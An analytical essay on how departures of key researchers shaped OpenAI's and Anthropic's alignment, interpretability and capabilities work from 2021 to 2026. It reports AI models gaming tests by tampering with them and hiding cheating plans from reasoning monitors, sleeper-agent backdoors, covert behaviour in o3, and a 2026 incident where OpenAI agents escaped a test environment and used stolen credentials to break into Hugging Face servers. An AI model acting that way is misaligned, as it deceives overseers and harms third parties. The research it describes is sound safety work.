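In March 2020, Olah's team at OpenAI began publishing Circuits, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. The series traced how simple detectors combine into more complex ones in neural networks that recognise images. For example, one neuron responded to cars because it took input from neurons that detected windows near the top of an area and wheels near the bottom.

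Anthropic's first major interpretability paper, published in December 2021, applied the same approach to very small language models built on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The researchers found components that look back through a text for an earlier use of the current word and copy what came next. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", these components make the model more likely to follow the next "Mrs" with "Dalloway". A second paper, in March 2022, argued that similar components help larger models learn from examples in a prompt, although the evidence for large models was less direct.

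Anthropic also benefited from a change in Olah's programme, which moved from image models to language models just as language models were becoming central to the industry.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, writes in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that most interpretability research there stopped after the split. He adds that several members of Olah's team were still at the company but that most had moved to other subjects. At least one skilled researcher moved from alignment to capabilities within OpenAI. Michael Petrov, a coauthor of the first Circuits article, later led the work on hardware correctness for training GPT-4.

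The change did not show at first in the number of papers published. OpenAI researchers and their former colleagues continued to publish Circuits articles in early 2021. In March they also described neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and written names of the same person. These articles mostly reported work done before the split.

OpenAI's next substantial interpretability paper seems to have come out in May 2023, about two years after the last Circuits article. The researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of what each of 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2 responded to, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Most scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The team included Jan Leike, who had joined OpenAI in January 2021 to lead alignment research, and Jeff Wu from the human-feedback team.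 Two other members, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had cowritten the first Circuits article, so OpenAI had kept some of the necessary expertise throughout the gap.

### Human feedback continued under new leaders

The human-feedback programme began with a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked closer to what they wanted. A second model learned to predict their choices and used those predictions to score the robot's behaviour, and the robot trained to raise its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

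By 2020, the team was applying this method to language models. Christiano (2020), in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, described a team of seven and how it divided its effort:

- 20% went to improving the behaviour of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold to other companies.
- 60% went to tasks that people find hard to judge, such as summarising a text too long for the human trainers to read.
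- 20% went to conceptual research and to experiments with debates between people.

Hilton reported that in August 2022 four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Leike replaced Christiano as the team's leader almost immediately. He was unusually well suited to the role because he had helped develop the team's main method as a coauthor of the 2017 paper while at DeepMind.

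The team's best-known result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022 and described in a paper that March. To train it, people first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked several answers to the same request, and another model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that the second model would rank highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

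Long Ouyang and Wu, the first two authors on InstructGPT, had worked under Christiano, as had Ryan Lowe, who led the project with Leike. Christiano and Askell were also authors, for work they had done before leaving. InstructGPT therefore came partly from the old team, and it developed work that had taken up only a fifth of that team's effort in 2020. The team also continued its research on tasks that are hard to judge, and in September 2021 it published a method for summarising whole books.

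Hilton's account is favourable to OpenAI, and Altman and another executive reviewed a draft. The count of seven people also leaves out Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team and coauthored the team's 2020 paper on summaries. Hilton later added that the count gave an incomplete picture of the split. He also estimated that OpenAI had about 30 researchers working on alignment and 100 on capabilities in 2022. If that is roughly right, alignment research at OpenAI grew after the departures, even though interpretability did not.

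After the split, OpenAI and Anthropic both developed the method of training models with human feedback, whereas interpretability research mostly moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. When it launched, Anthropic (2021) listed learning from human preferences among its team's earlier research. It soon used human feedback to train models to be "helpful and harmless", as it described when it raised more money in 2022.

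### Capabilities from 2021 to GPT-4

OpenAI kept releasing important models after the split. GPT-3 authors who had stayed played leading roles in many of them:

| Release | What it did | GPT-3 author in a leading role |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, January 2021 | Matched images with descriptions | Alec Radford |
| DALL·E, January 2021 | Made images from descriptions | Aditya Ramesh |
| Codex, summer 2021 | Wrote computer code | Mark Chen |
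| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Made better images | Aditya Ramesh |
| Whisper, September 2022 | Transcribed speech | Alec Radford |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Processed text and images far more capably than GPT-3 | Nick Ryder |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, building it on an improved version of GPT-3 and training it with methods similar to InstructGPT's. CLIP and the first DALL·E came out too soon after Amodei's exit to show much about its effects. The later releases are better evidence that OpenAI could still produce major results.

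Any delay caused by the departures would most likely appear between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months later. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 27 months after presenting GPT-3, and released it seven months later. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, DeepMind and Google published language models that outscored GPT-3 on most standard tests.

When it released GPT-4, OpenAI said it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its training software and designing a new supercomputer with Microsoft. Losing Brown and Mann, who had helped build the old system, may have slowed this work, but GPT-4 would probably have needed new software and hardware even if they had stayed. Because there are only two gaps between models to compare, a delay of several months could easily go unnoticed.

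The departures also gave other people more important roles. Hagey and Jin report that the Amodeis had kept Brockman off the language project, but he later led the infrastructure work for GPT-4's training. Jakub Pachocki, who appeared in the GPT-3 paper only in the acknowledgements, for suggesting tasks, led the training overall. OpenAI also kept using scaling laws after losing Kaplan and McCandlish. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to accurately predict GPT-4's final error in predicting text. By then the basic method was public, so OpenAI did not need its inventors to apply it.

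### Why only interpretability stopped

Whether all or only part of a team left does not fully explain which research programmes survived at OpenAI. The human feedback programme continued with most of its team, but the interpretability programme stopped even though several of Olah's experienced colleagues had also stayed.

The programmes differed in at least two other ways. Human-feedback research had a new leader within weeks, while nobody seems to have taken over from Olah in the same way. Human feedback was also useful to the business, whereas interpretability had no comparable use in a product. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and Christiano had pointed out before the split that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's profits.

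The second difference supports the rival explanation that OpenAI's priorities were changing anyway. The company began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, six months before Amodei left. When it announced his exit, it also gave Mira Murati responsibility for research, product and partnerships, and described a closer integration of research, product and safety. On this view, OpenAI would have cut back interpretability and expanded human feedback even if nobody had left.

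The change in priorities explains the growth of human feedback well, since the team was already applying its methods to OpenAI's product. It explains the sudden stop in interpretability less well, because OpenAI had continued to fund Olah's team after it started selling GPT-3. Olah's departure is a more direct explanation, though the change in priorities may explain why OpenAI took so long to rebuild the programme. Hilton believed that researchers largely chose OpenAI's research directions, and that its leaders would have welcomed anyone talented enough to start a new alignment project. If so, the delay was due more to the lack of someone to lead interpretability than to opposition from the company.

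The two explanations are also hard to separate because the departures may have helped change OpenAI's priorities. Amodei had wanted a company that put much less weight on selling products. After he and his allies left, OpenAI had fewer senior people to argue for that.

### A second alignment programme and a new competitor

The split probably increased the total amount of alignment research. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and another $580 million in 2022, and planned to spend much of it on interpretability, reliability and human feedback. The first round's investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who were already known for funding work on risks from AI and might not have given the same money to OpenAI. The founders also kept their established working relationships with each other, which the studies of inventors suggest are hard to replace. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired new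 alignment researchers.

Supporters of Anthropic argue that it also makes other companies safer. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei says that if most of the industry behaves responsibly, the rest will have little choice but to adopt the same standards. A responsible company can only have this effect if it is important enough for others to notice, which gives it a reason to build models as capable as theirs.

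That is also the main objection to Anthropic. Hao argues that it pursued larger models as relentlessly as OpenAI did. She reports that the founders believed they had to leave quickly because rising training costs would soon make it too expensive to start a competitor. Competition has since affected both companies. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admits the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that the wish to beat Anthropic has at times caused tension among OpenAI executives, including over how soon to go public.

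Anthropic probably did not start the race, however. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, after ChatGPT had prompted Google and others to speed up. Hilton thought GPT-3 and its commercial release had made companies more competitive about language models well before that. Anthropic's founders bear some responsibility for this, since several of them built GPT-3, but they did so while at OpenAI.

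It is harder to say what would have happened if they had stayed. OpenAI would have kept a very experienced team and might have trained its next model sooner. But Hao also reports that Amodei had wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so the public might have waited longer for them.

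## OpenAI after its 2024 departures

Jan Leike took over OpenAI's human-feedback team soon after the founders of Anthropic left, and he left for Anthropic in May 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI had also lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and several other senior researchers. Its capabilities research continued under people who already held important posts. Its main alignment team broke up, and much of its later alignment research was on different problems.

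Both kinds of research lost leaders at the same company within eight months, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between labs. The best-known departures were:

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Went on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | May | Found Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May | Join Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, and Leike's successor | August | Join Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
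| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September | Found Thinking Machines |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | September | Advise Thinking Machines |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president for post-training | September | Join Thinking Machines, then return to OpenAI |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI Readiness | October | Work independently on AI policy |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | November | Join Thinking Machines |
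| Alec Radford | Lead researcher on the first GPT models | December | Do independent research and advise Thinking Machines |

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they argued that existing methods would not be enough, because training with human feedback works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad, and people won't be able to do this reliably once a system is much smarter than they are. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

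They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. The work had three parts:

- To train the system, they would use AI to help people judge other AI systems' work, and study how models apply what they have learned to tasks that people can't check.
- To check the result, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
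- To test the whole process, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them.

Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That team had already been training AI systems to help people evaluate answers and to do alignment research. Superalignment was therefore largely the old programme with a more ambitious goal, a more powerful sponsor in Sutskever, and a promise of resources.

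OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on alignment over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the alignment team who said nobody explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year.

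The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could have shrunk quickly even if OpenAI had kept the most generous version of the promise. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, for example, 20% of the 2023 total would have been 10% of the total a year later and 5% after two years.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. McGrew told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. One of the six said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

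All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so the amount of compute the team received is unknown. OpenAI could in principle have kept its promise by providing most of the compute in the fourth year, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

### How the team lost its leaders

Sutskever stopped leading the team about six months before he resigned in May 2024. In November 2023, he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. People familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever never came back to work after that and played no part in directing the team. Any measure of how losing him affected alignment research should therefore treat November 2023 as the date he left. Using May 2024 would count half a year of his absence as time when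 he was leading the team.

The same people said that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing to win it computing power. Five of them said the shortages got worse after the fight over Altman, as one would expect if a star's authority had protected the team. One disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarises his complaint as too few resources and too little say over the company's work. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, of whom there were about 25, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company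 would fold their work into its broader research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They did not address how much computing power the team had received. They stressed rigorous testing, security and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interprets this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. OpenAI's later papers partly support this interpretation.

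Schulman, who had helped create ChatGPT, took over Leike's responsibilities. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He also said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment, which differs sharply from Leike's account. That statement went further than politeness required, though people often are polite when they leave.

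Other alignment researchers left around the same time. Fortune (2024) names seven besides Schulman, Leike and Sutskever, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told the magazine that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate depends on whom he counted.

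Brundage's AGI Readiness team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When he left in October, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members. The team had mostly done policy work, so losing it affected the safety advice OpenAI received more than the company's alignment research.

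The safety systems unit, by contrast, continued under Johannes Heidecke after Weng left in November. She had built up the unit, which had more than 80 staff and developed safeguards for products such as ChatGPT. As in 2021, the safety work that continued after its leader left was the work OpenAI needed to sell its models.

### OpenAI's alignment papers from June 2024

The Superalignment team published its best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. Burns and colleagues used a weak model to stand in for a human supervisor and a strong one for a superhuman AI system. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor, and with an improved method it performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It still fell short of its full ability, so the experiment also suggested that human feedback alone might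 work poorly on superhuman systems.

Three more papers from the old team followed in June and July 2024. Leike was a coauthor of all of them, though he had already gone:

- Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, separated GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which matched recognisable concepts.
- McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. When the code contained mistakes that a language model had made naturally, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.
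- Kirchner and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a model to write solutions to mathematical problems that a weaker model could check. This also made the solutions easier for people to check.

The team's papers kept appearing in the summer of 2024, after it broke up, because it had already finished most of the work. Someone counting them might have concluded that the team was thriving. Output also held up at first among the medical-school coauthors, but at OpenAI the delay before output fell was a matter of weeks.

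Weng's unit published *Rule Based Rewards* in July 2024, with Weng and Schulman among the coauthors. Mu and colleagues wrote rules for safe answers and had a language model score how well each answer followed them, which reduced the need for human feedback.

OpenAI's next major alignment method appeared in December 2024, after both of them had left. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues taught models to reason about the company's safety rules before answering. They first gave a model the rules and collected examples in which it discussed them before answering. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it had to recall the rules. Finally, they had a second model, which had the rules, score further answers from the first, and trained the first model to score higher.

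Several of the researchers behind this new method, including Heidecke, had already worked on *Rule Based Rewards*, and Manas Joglekar had worked on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The method also depended on a new capability, since it needed models that reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI had first released that September.

Those models led to another new line of research, on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, about a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A second model caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it had access to the first model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it had access only to the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it learned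 to leave its plans out of the written reasoning and often continued to cheat.

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues used the old team's interpretability method to study models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in one narrow subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they found internal patterns that could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. In November, Gao and colleagues trained small models with most of their connections set to zero, which made their workings much easier to trace.

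OpenAI also began training models not to act secretively. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, adapted deliberative alignment for this purpose. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% after it. Part of the drop may be because the model recognised more often that it was being tested. In December, Joglekar and colleagues trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession" of any rules it had broken, and rewarded the confession only for honesty.

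Sorted by topic, the main papers show which parts of the programme lasted:

| Topic | Main OpenAI papers | After the team broke up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models with weaker supervisors | Burns, December 2023 | Apparently ended |
| AI systems that help people judge answers | McAleese, June 2024; Kirchner, July 2024 | Few direct successors |
| Interpretability | Gao, June 2024; Wang, June 2025; Gao, November 2025 | Continued |
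| Training on written safety rules | Mu, July 2024; Guan, December 2024 | Continued in a new form |
| Monitoring a model's reasoning | Baker, March 2025 | Began |
| Covert behaviour and honesty about it | Schoen, September 2025; Joglekar, December 2025 | Began |

OpenAI continued only the topics whose specialists had stayed. The June 2024 interpretability paper's first two authors, Leo Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour, both worked on later papers on the subject. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had twelve authors, but seven of them had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024.

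Three of the others, Bowen Baker, Gao and Joglekar, were first authors on important papers in 2025. They may have had more room to lead after the team's senior members left, as Tzabbar and Kehoe found among the colleagues of collaborative stars in biotechnology. But researchers normally take on bigger projects as they gain experience, so the three might have led such papers anyway.

### What Leike and Schulman added at Anthropic

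Within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the Superalignment team's work. Several of his former colleagues followed, so he kept working with some of the same people.

The clearest continuation is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, including Burns and Leike. Like *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it addresses how to train a model on tasks that people can't judge well. The researchers had a model label examples itself instead of using a weaker supervisor, searched for labels that were consistent with each other, and trained the model on those. On several tasks this worked about as well as training on correct labels. OpenAI seems to have published no comparable successor by the end of 2025, so work on this topic largely moved with the people who had developed it.

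The Superalignment plan also called for training misaligned models on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. Leike and Kirchner both co-wrote the paper, but Anthropic would probably have done this research without them. In January 2024, four months before Leike arrived, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained models with hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training did not remove it.

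Leike also coauthored *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Sharma and colleagues built filters to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous information. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The paper has more than 40 authors, so it is hard to tell from the author list what Leike contributed.

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months before moving to Thinking Machines. He, Leike and Uesato coauthored *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. Schulman also coauthored *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for contradictions in companies' written rules for their models.

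Anthropic's study of hints came out within weeks of Baker's paper on monitoring at OpenAI. Baker's paper found that a model's reasoning can expose cheating, and the study of hints found that the reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. Both labs probably took up the subject because reasoning models had arrived, rather than because of staff changes at either lab. The field probably lost little alignment research overall when Leike and his colleagues moved, and work on their most distinctive topic continued at Anthropic, but OpenAI lost their help with its own models.

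### Reasoning models and GPT-5

Capabilities research at OpenAI continued without a similar pause. On 12 September 2024, the company released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, rewarding steps that led to correct results. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May.

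Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their departures on 25 September, less than two weeks after that release. OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, in December and released it in April 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and combined a fast model with a reasoning model. It came 29 months after GPT-4, which had come 34 months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. Model names are a marketing decision, so these intervals are only a rough guide, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

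The people who left had contributed to this success. OpenAI's credits for o1 list Sutskever as a foundational contributor. He, Leike and Schulman also coauthored *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), which found that rewarding each correct step in a mathematical solution worked better than rewarding only correct final answers. By the time they left, many colleagues understood this line of research. Other companies could learn it too, and in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a competitive reasoning model and its training method.

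OpenAI also had successors ready. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the training of GPT-4, became chief scientist as soon as Sutskever resigned. Mark Chen, who had led the work on Codex, took over the research organisation when McGrew left. Both had helped lead the development of o1. The alignment team's new leader, by contrast, left within three months.

Pre-training on text appears to have become less productive. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time but did worse on mathematics than a much smaller reasoning model. The departures of Sutskever and Radford, who had both been central to OpenAI's earlier pre-training, are a weak explanation for this decline. Radford was still at the company for most of GPT-4.5's development, and Sutskever argued in December 2024 that pre-training was approaching its limits because the supply of human text was not growing.

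OpenAI's lead over its rivals shrank. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff to treat improving ChatGPT as an emergency. The departures may have contributed, but Google has its own chips and far more money than OpenAI, and might have caught up anyway. It is also too early to rule out a gradual loss of ideas, because the decline among medical-school coauthors took three to four years to become clear, and by December 2026 Radford had been gone for only two.

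### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

The field's loss depends partly on what these researchers did next. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The Associated Press article *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* (2024) describes the company as having a single goal and a business model that would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

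By 14 November 2026, Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product, paper or demonstration in its 29 months of existence, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). FutureSearch counts $8 billion in funding, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026, and about 50 employees. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that an investor predicted in August that the company would launch its first model within days, but no launch followed.

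Sutskever's research at Safe Superintelligence has not necessarily failed. Nvidia invested after seeing some of it, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying that his company has "research that is worthy of scaling up". The deal will increase Safe Superintelligence's computing power about tenfold. However, Nvidia also sells the chips, so its investment is not neutral evidence of the research's quality. For researchers elsewhere, Sutskever's move has so far had nearly the same effect as a death, because they can't use or check any alignment method he may have found.

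Murati's company, Thinking Machines, has been more open. The encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab* lists Zoph, Weng and Schulman among its founding team, with McGrew and Radford as advisers. By its launch in February 2025, the company had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI and other competitors. In October 2025 it released its first product, Tinker, a service for adapting existing models to particular tasks. It also published several pieces of research on training methods.

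Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, in July 2026. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). The company emphasised that users could customise the model and did not present it as the strongest available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling's final stage of training used data from other open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a version roughly a quarter of the size that performed about as well.

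Thinking Machines Lab introduced a second generation in November. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scores the new model at 31 on an index of general ability, up from 13 for Inkling-Small. It matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and would have been the best model from outside China with downloadable weights. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that it held the weights back at first so that outsiders could finish testing the model's safety. This is quick progress for a company less than two years old, but Murati's team had taken 17 months to release its first model, which the team itself said was behind the best.

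Thinking Machines also lost founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025, and Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Murati had dismissed Zoph the same week, and the two companies disagreed about the reasons. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites reports that Lia Guy would also move to OpenAI. Schulman remained at Thinking Machines as chief scientist, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*. Safe Superintelligence lost Gross to Meta in 2025.

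Kahn and Goldman suggest that new labs can't match the pay and computing power of established ones. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the moves were mainly about money, though unclear product plans had also frustrated some staff. The stock analysts Groysberg and colleagues studied had similar difficulties after moving to weaker firms or starting new activities.

Some of OpenAI's losses were temporary. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz came back, but to its product organisation rather than their old research posts, and all three had worked mainly on capabilities. None of the best-known alignment researchers who left in 2024 seems to have returned.

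### Lost people or lost resources

The dispute over resources began before most of the alignment researchers left. If Kahn's sources are right, Superalignment was already short of computing power in the winter of 2023–24, when Leike and nearly all of his team were still there. Anyone who dated the loss to May 2024 would therefore mistake some of the harm that made Leike leave for an effect of his departure.

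But losing Sutskever may have worsened the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power. Most of Kahn's sources thought it grew worse once he could no longer argue for the team. Economists would count this as an effect of losing a star's authority rather than his ideas. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence of this effect in medicine, but scientists there could apply to an outside body for grants, while the Superalignment team had to get its computing power from the company's own managers.

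OpenAI also chose to dissolve the team. About 25 members remained after Leike resigned, and the company could have tried to keep them together under a new leader, as it had with the human-feedback team in 2021.

A shortage of resources does not explain everything, however, because the researchers who stayed published some of OpenAI's most influential alignment papers in 2025 and had access to its latest models for several of them. Most of that research concerned problems in models the company was already building or selling. This fits what Altman and Brockman had said they wanted in May 2024, but reasoning models would have attracted alignment researchers to those problems anyway.

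What happened to individual topics points more towards the loss of people. Interpretability had little more commercial use than *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, yet it continued at OpenAI, where Gao and Dupré la Tour had stayed. Research on weak supervisors continued at Anthropic, where Burns and Leike had gone. With only two topics to compare, this could be a coincidence. Most plausibly, the fight over resources broke up the team and drove out many of its members, and where each member chose to work then determined which lab continued each line of research.

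## Safety departures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Johannes Heidecke, who took over OpenAI's safety systems unit after Lilian Weng left in 2024, was leaving by July 2026. Within three months the company had also dismissed three safety researchers and lost the person who led the writing of its safety reports. At Anthropic, a little-known researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning that drew millions of views. These exits are too recent to have had a measurable effect on research. So far they have had more effect on public debate, and perhaps on what OpenAI's remaining safety staff feel free to say.

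### Heidecke and the merger of safety with research

*Wired* reported Heidecke's exit on 10 July, according to Stan. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. His later work included tests for dangerous abilities and the research behind *Rule Based Rewards* and *Deliberative Alignment*, so OpenAI lost a researcher as well as a manager. But both papers had several other authors and OpenAI had published the methods, so the company is unlikely to have lost the ability to use them.

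The merger could have a larger effect than the loss of Heidecke's own research, because it changes who decides between safety and other work. A vice-president who runs both can give a safety project more computing time without negotiating with another department. The same person can also take that time away, and there may be nobody of similar rank responsible only for safety who could object. Members of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024, had complained that they lacked a powerful enough advocate. The budgets for staff and computing time would show whether Glaese has become that advocate or has too many other priorities.

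Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. Gizmodo compares leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. Gizmodo's list of earlier exits includes Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage. The comparison exaggerates a little, since these people ran different teams and safety systems had only two permanent leaders in this period, Weng and Heidecke. Still, a safety systems researcher planning a three-year project would have had good reason to wonder who would be in charge when it ended.

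### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July, OpenAI also revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and get information they needed for a task. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR published a detailed report in late August.

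About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. They describe their jobs in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni):

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Coauthor of the company's safety strategy; studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | Alignment research at Anthropic |
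| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Founding member of Apollo Research |

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) describes Wang's position more modestly, as a program manager on the safety team.

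None of the three had run a department like Heidecke's, but Korbak and Balesni specialized in reading models' reasoning, a subject OpenAI had only begun to publish on in 2025. Before joining the company, the three had started a position paper about it with researchers from across the industry, and two of them were its lead authors. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become less readable. When OpenAI lost the two specialists, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said publicly that the method was fragile and getting less reliable.

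Accounts of when the dismissals were announced differ because OpenAI made two statements. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on Thursday 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed it to CBS News the same day (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers published their letter on 8 October. OpenAI defended the dismissals on X on 9 October, and some reports treat that as the announcement. Neither side gives the exact day of the dismissals, but on 8 and 9 October both said they happened "last week", so they must have taken place between about 28 September and 1 October.

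### Two accounts of the dismissals

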